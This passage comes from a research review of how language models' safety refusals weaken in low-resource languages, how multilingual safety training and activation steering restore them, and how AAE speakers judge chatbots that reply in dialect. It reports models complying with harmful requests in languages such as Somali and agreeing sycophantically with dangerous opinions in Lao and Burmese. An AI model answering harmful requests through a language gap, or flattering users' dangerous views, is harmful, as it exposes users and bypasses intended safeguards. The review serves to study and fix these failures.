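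Part of the conflict between the two studies arises because they measured different things. Aziz and colleagues measured how well a score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, while Oppong and colleagues measured the size of the gap between the two groups' average scores. If harmless prompts average 0 in both English and Hausa, and harmful ones average 10 in English and 1 in Hausa, the gap in Hausa is only 10% as large. But the score will still separate the Hausa prompts almost perfectly if individual prompts vary by just a tenth of a point around their group's average.

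Small size can't account for all of it. Several of Oppong's figures are below zero, meaning harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, which the thermometer explanation doesn't allow. Swahili in Qwen 2.5 scored −1%, yet Aziz and colleagues examined the same model at almost the same stage of processing and found that harmful and harmless Swahili prompts could be separated far better than chance. Differences between the two sets of prompts may explain the conflict. Aziz's harmful prompts come largely from collections of blunt demands for dangerous help, while the harmless ones are everyday tasks, so a score could separate them by subject without detecting intent. Oppong's harmful prompts come from a collection of questions that a model shouldn't answer, some of which may look more innocent. AfriGuard's prompts, which pair safe and unsafe requests about the same situation, would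 be a better test of whether a model recognises harm in Hausa.

Oppong and colleagues also compared literal translations with versions that native speakers had rewritten to sound local. Inside the models, the two kinds of prompt differed from harmless ones in almost the same way, with similarities of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. Changing the language had a far larger effect than making the prompt sound local. The researchers looked only at internal states, so they can't say whether the models answered the two versions differently.

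The refusal figures also don't fully support the phrase "action failures". Aziz and colleagues describe models that answer harmful requests in low-resource languages, but their judge recorded only whether a model refused. They infer that the models were still answering normally because they refused few harmless prompts in those languages (9.8%), but a model that writes nonsense wouldn't refuse those prompts either. Dahir tested the same three models and a fourth, and found that nonsense replies accounted for most of the missing refusals in Somali. The models may therefore have failed to refuse partly because they had trouble writing any sensible reply.

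### What more safety training achieves

Adding languages to safety training usually helps, though the best experiment had mixed results on how many are needed. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built preference pairs in 12 European languages, including English, German, Slovenian and Latvian. Each pair had a harmful question, a refusal marked as better and a harmful answer marked as worse. They used DPO to train two sizes of Llama that someone else had already modified to stop refusing. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses across all 12 languages.

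| Version | Preference pairs | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals disabled | none | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| Trained on English only | 2,889 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Trained on all but English | 31,779 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Trained on all 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Training on English data alone removed most of the harm in both models. The larger, 70B model still had high unsafe rates in Slovenian (19.8%) and Slovak (13.5%), and training on all 12 languages cut these to 1.5% and 0.7%. For the smaller model, English alone worked slightly better than all 12 languages, with a twelfth of the data. The paper's conclusion that English isn't enough therefore rests mainly on the 70B model. But the multilingual version of that model had 12 times as many examples, and nobody trained a version on the same number of English pairs (34,668), so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the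 extra data.

Both models had also learned to refuse before somebody disabled the behaviour, so a little English data may have restored refusal rather than taught it from scratch. The preferred answer to every training question was a refusal, and every question in the safety test was harmful, so the low rates can't show whether the models began refusing harmless questions too.

For African languages, Azime and colleagues fine-tuned a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Earth, on example answers from AfriGuard. Its F1 score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones rose from 75.5 to 86.8. It also gave fewer broken answers to harmful prompts and more real refusals. Supervised fine-tuning probably worked because it can teach some language and some safety together, and the failure involved both.

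Aziz and colleagues improved refusals without retraining the model. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to reset the cut-off for the internal score, then steered the model towards refusing or answering accordingly. In the six low-resource languages, the unadjusted models refused harmful prompts about 34 points more often than harmless ones, and the adjustment widened this gap to 54.5 points. The method compensates for an internal score that is too low, but it can't improve how well a model writes Khmer.

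Lemofouet and colleagues' review gives reasons for caution about scaling up such methods. One study found that safety training mainly helped languages that were already common in pretraining. In another, 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi preference examples worked as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In a third, training open models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini made harmful requests succeed up to 16.6 points more often, because the training data included ambiguous refusals. Teaching a model a new language from entirely harmless text can also weaken its earlier safety training, so a developer who adds Somali should retest the model's safety in its other languages.

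### Annotators' values or missing coverage?

The gap between English and Somali seems to come mainly from coverage, not annotators' values. The clearest sign is that the models also fail on harmless prompts. It's hard to imagine a community whose values call for incoherent text in reply to a question about explosives or a harmless one.

Another way to test this is to measure whether models agree with users' opinions. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six models statements of opinion in 38 languages, each with two ready-made replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. They calculated which reply each model assigned a higher probability. The models wrote nothing themselves, so bad grammar couldn't affect the result.

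Every model agreed more often in languages that are almost absent from instruction training, such as Lao and Burmese. The developers of Gemma 3 and of Sarvam-M, which is built for Indian languages, had made a special effort to cover more languages. In these two models, the gap between high-resource languages and a middle group that includes Hindi and Tamil nearly disappeared, at +0.8 and −1.0 points. But Sarvam-M agreed 36.4 points more often in the group with Lao and Burmese than in high-resource languages, so it was far less resistant in languages it didn't cover than in those it did.

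The gap also hardly varied by subject. For Qwen 2.5, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics such as technology and 19.8 on dangerous ones such as illegal activities. If the gap came from a difference in values, it should be larger on some subjects than on others.

With this method, a model that understands nothing would choose each reply about half the time, so a rise towards 50% might reflect only a lack of understanding. Random choice doesn't explain why several models chose the reply that agreed with a dangerous opinion more than 70% of the time in the least-covered languages, although a tendency to favour replies that repeat the user's words might. Either way, poor coverage explains the pattern more easily than annotators' opinions do.

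A model may refuse less in a language because it has too little text to understand it, or because it has enough text but no examples of refusing in it. Models split Somali words into more than two pieces on average, while most English words stay whole, and Shah and colleagues found more agreement in languages with more splitting. But among Dahir's four models, Aya split Somali less than Llama or Qwen did and still refused the least. A model with too little text needs more pretraining data, while one that lacks only refusal examples might need just a few thousand preference pairs, or even the 64 examples that Aziz and colleagues used.

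Values matter for a different part of the problem, deciding what a model should refuse once it understands the request. Annotators in Ottawa and Hong Kong may disagree about when a model should refuse to share private information, and a Nigerian panel may consider a joke about an ethnic group more dangerous than an American panel would. None of the benchmarks has panels from two countries rate the same answers, so nobody knows how large any such differences are. For the smaller models, it would be premature to hire local annotators for Somali preference data, because they would seldom have two readable answers to choose between.

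## What speakers of non-standard varieties say they want

Some speakers of African American English (AAE) want a chatbot to understand their dialect but dislike it when the chatbot uses it. Several widely used models can write fluent AAE, so researchers can ask speakers whether they want answers in it. A user who writes "I be freezing up every time I present" can have separate preferences about whether the chatbot understands that this happens regularly, whether it replies in AAE or Standard American English, and whether its advice is warm or blunt.

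### When imitation is welcome

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye et al., 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE. The survey described situations such as using an assistant at work, contacting a customer-service bot, taking an online course, and writing emails or text messages with autocomplete. For each, participants chose whether the system should always use SAE, always use AAE, match the user automatically or let the user switch. They could also say they didn't mind as long as it worked.

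The most popular choices overall were Standard American English (SAE) and a switch between varieties. Participants preferred SAE for email but found automatic matching more acceptable for text messages. Users send autocompleted text under their own names, so SAE might sound wrong in a text to a friend, and African American English (AAE) might seem risky in an email to an employer.

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans want, at a minimum, the option of African American English in chatbots. But people may choose to have the option without intending to use it, since having it doesn't inconvenience them. The participants were also responding to descriptions of chatbots rather than using them.

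In a second part, 228 Black Americans rated actual text without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Three models had written continuations of interviews with Black Americans and of tweets in AAE. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4o mini's interview text scored 1.18 for containing features of AAE, while the interviewees' own words scored 0.18. The paper counts this as a success, though it acknowledges that some speakers might find so much dialect excessive. Labov found that speakers use features such as the missing "is" only some of the time, so a model that scores higher than they do may be overusing them.

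The mockery ratings also suggest this. In both the interviews and the tweets, raters scored all three models' text higher than the human text for sounding like somebody making fun of Black speech. The difference was statistically significant only for Llama's tweets (0.14, against −0.79 for people's), and on average raters disagreed that the other models' text was mocking.

### Chatbots that answer in dialect

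When AAE speakers compare actual replies, they tend to prefer SAE. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of Queer slang, the vocabulary associated with LGBTQ+ communities. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They got suggestions in SAE for one video and in their own variety for the other. They could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

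The table shows which version did better and by how many standard deviations.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | SAE, 0.12 | No clear difference |
| Trust | SAE, 0.19 | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | SAE, 0.20 | No clear difference |
| Less frustration | SAE, 0.21 | SAE, 0.25 |
| Sense of connection | No clear difference | Slang, 0.23 |
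| Overall preference | SAE, 0.44 | No clear difference |

For AAE speakers, the overall preference corresponds to roughly 60 to 70% choosing the SAE version, depending on how the effect is calculated. The other differences are small. These figures exclude participants who didn't think the chatbot had used their variety successfully, so a failure to recognise the dialect can't explain the result.

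Basoah and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to the chatbot's failure to use AAE naturally and respectfully. Participants' own comments point more to clarity and suitability for the task. The researchers labelled 78 of the AAE speakers' comments as describing the SAE version as easy to understand and 58 as describing it as formal. They labelled only 17 as calling the AAE version unnatural and 7 as calling it disrespectful. Speakers of Queer slang complained of disrespect more often, in about 26 comments, yet had no overall preference for SAE. (The researchers developed the labels separately for each group, so the counts aren't strictly comparable.)

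The groups may also differ because many AAE speakers learn AAE at home as children, whereas people usually pick up Queer slang later. One participant enjoyed being called "diva" by a machine, but a machine that uses the language of someone's family may seem more intrusive.

Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, tested longer conversations in healthcare, education, shopping, customer service and companionship. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's side of 100 dialogues in light, medium or heavy AAE. Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and used it often rated the results. The SAE version scored best on every quality, with the largest advantages in trustworthiness and in how well the chatbot suited its role. Heavy AAE scored worst. Its main difference from the lighter versions was that it had many more respelled words, so raters may have disliked it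 partly because it read as caricature. Raters also said that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the instructions had specified a middle-aged woman.

The result was different when eight students heard the dialogues aloud. Their favourite combination was an African American voice with SAE wording, which scored higher than a standard American voice on comprehension, ease of communication, similarity to the listener, suitability for the role and willingness to use the chatbot. Listeners may therefore welcome a familiar accent even if they don't want AAE grammar. But each voice was a copy of one person's, so the students may have preferred one speaker's voice for reasons other than accent.

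Neither experiment tested a chatbot that replies in AAE to users who use it themselves, which is the situation that matters most for a chatbot that adapts to its users. Basoah and colleagues asked their questions in SAE, and the users in Finch's dialogues also wrote or spoke SAE, so in both cases the chatbot was the first to use AAE. A person who does that can seem mocking or presumptuous, while one who replies to AAE in AAE may not.

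Preferences may also change with familiarity. Finch and colleagues suggest that people expect SAE from technology because they have rarely encountered anything else. One AAE speaker in the video experiment said the AAE version sounded as if it didn't know "how to speak proper English". If such reactions come from stigma that people learned at school, a developer who follows them will reinforce that stigma, but overriding them would mean telling AAE speakers which dialect they ought to want.

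### The work of being understood

Speakers disagree much less about wanting to be understood. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black American users of writing tools and watched them write a message to a close friend in their natural style. Participants complained that autocorrect turned their slang into nonsense and that spellcheckers underlined their names. One said, "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong".

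To avoid such failures, people change how they speak. According to Sandoval and colleagues, a 2024 study by Cunningham and colleagues found that AAE speakers often adapt their language in advance and that doing so leaves them frustrated and alienated. AIP Publishing describes a 2024 experiment in which AAE speakers varied their pitch less when they imagined talking to technology than when they imagined talking to a person. The researchers think people have learned a "mode" for getting machines to understand them.

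Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked 215 people in four places about the same burden. Most were Black residents of Atlanta, Black and French Creole residents of the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic residents of Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. When voice technology failed, 83% repeated themselves. Outside Atlanta, where the questionnaire was different, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words. In Atlanta, 58% said they code-switched or otherwise changed their speech.

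Half of all participants, and 80% of the small Tucson group (25 people), said they stopped using the technology when it failed. The paper calls this complete discontinuation, but every participant had reported using voice technology regularly, so many presumably meant that they gave up for the moment or stopped using one device.

The study had no speakers of Standard American English for comparison, so its percentages can't show how much of the trouble comes from dialect, since nearly everyone has had to repeat a command to a phone. Participants' accounts are more specific. Someone on the Gulf Coast used a "white voice" to get quick results from Siri, and another said Siri called the wrong person when given names with Black cultural roots. An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". A Navajo speaker in Tucson knew voice technology wasn't made for Native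 people but still wondered what they had done wrong each time it failed.

Typing avoids problems of accent but not of grammar. Amazon's shopping assistant, for example, had trouble with questions that left out "is". Users of a speech recogniser need little more than to be understood, so the survey provides little evidence of how they want a chatbot to reply. One participant of Guyanese heritage did ask for more, proposing a "Caribbean Alexa" with knowledge of Caribbean Creole and culture.

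All of these participants lived in the United States, and preferences may differ elsewhere. For example, an Egyptian who asks a chatbot a casual question might find a reply in Modern Standard Arabic much stranger than an AAE speaker finds a reply in SAE.

### Wanting understanding but not imitation

In the interview study, Basoah and colleagues gave ChatGPT a message each participant had written in their own style and asked it to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular. One participant gave the result an "A for effort". Another said it seemed to draw on 1970s films with Black characters, and that having ChatGPT continue her words was "almost disrespectful". She still wanted AI to understand AAE, and thought it could sometimes reply in AAE if it avoided stereotypes. Two others suggested that tools able to communicate in AAE would be more inclusive.

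These wishes are compatible. Understanding "I be freezing up" saves the user from rephrasing it, whereas replying in AAE adds nothing to the advice and makes the chatbot sound like a member of a community it doesn't belong to. Several participants also used AI to make their emails sound more professional, which requires a tool to understand AAE and write SAE.

The interviews also touched on values. The participant who disliked ChatGPT's imitation said she wouldn't use it to plan a lesson on Black history, because it might cover the main events but leave out their consequences for Black people. Another participant feared that it would repeat misinformation and couldn't explain how white supremacy works. A chatbot could make or avoid these mistakes in SAE or in perfect AAE. Two interviews can't show how common such concerns are, and the dialect experiments don't test them, because Finch and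 colleagues deliberately kept the content of the replies the same.

Mire and colleagues found that reward models score SAE answers higher even when the question is in AAE. Many AAE speakers might prefer SAE answers too when seeking medical or factual advice, so hiring them as annotators could leave that bias in place. Developers could not infer from those preferences that AAE speakers don't mind when a model misreads AAE. A reward model that always favours SAE would also serve them badly when they want help texting a friend.

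### Who should collect and control dialect data?

The usual remedy for misunderstanding is to collect more dialect data, and many of the people affected are willing to help. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% said they would provide voice samples to improve recognition, 17.9% said maybe and 6.6% said no. Willingness was lowest in Atlanta, at 61.9%. The question was only about improving recognition, so people who said yes did not necessarily consent to other uses of their recordings.

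One of those other uses is surveillance. More accurate transcription of AAE could reduce the harm that misrecognition can cause when police or moderators rely on automatic transcripts, but it also makes AAE speakers easier to monitor. Detecting AAE automatically can also amount to guessing a user's race, and Sandoval and colleagues note that employers and schools have long discriminated against people for their speech or writing. A switch that the user controls avoids this guess.

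Sandoval and colleagues argue that the benefits of AAE in chatbots outweigh the risks, and that models will get better at AAE as more Black Americans use it with them. More data could plausibly reduce caricature such as exaggerated spelling or dated slang. It wouldn't resolve objections to appropriation, since people who hold them might find a more convincing imitation worse. One participant in the video experiment disliked the idea of AI using AAE "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black".

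Developers can address part of this objection by collecting data only to teach models to understand AAE. They could train a chatbot on questions in AAE paired with answers in SAE, and have it reply in AAE only to users who turn that option on. Contributors would still have to trust the company not to reuse their words to teach a model to imitate them.

Some participants cared about the terms of the exchange as well as its purpose. An Atlanta participant who felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" by voice technology was willing to contribute recordings but expected to be paid. In the interview study, one participant wanted both sides to collaborate and share information, rather than have a company watch people and take what it needs. Liang and Wassink therefore call for payment, shared decisions and accountability for past harm. Payment is the easiest of these to provide, but it gives contributors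 no say over what happens to the data later.

A few projects offer partial models for sharing control. Liang and Wassink had the Seattle Black Community Advisory Board review their questionnaire and changed it in response, which gave the board influence over the research, though less than control of a dataset would. Liang and Wassink also cite a 2025 study of participatory approaches to speech technology for Australian Aboriginal English, which found both opportunities and risks. Latimer, a commercial chatbot sometimes called "the Black ChatGPT", is built around the experiences of Black and brown people, but a company can build such a product without giving its users control of their data.

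None of the user experiments tested whether it matters to AAE speakers who builds the system. Researchers could test this by showing people identical AAE replies and varying only who they say built the system: a general technology company, a team of Black developers, or a community organisation that owns the data. If the replies were equally unpopular in all three cases, community control wouldn't make the imitation more welcome, though it might still be fairer to contributors.
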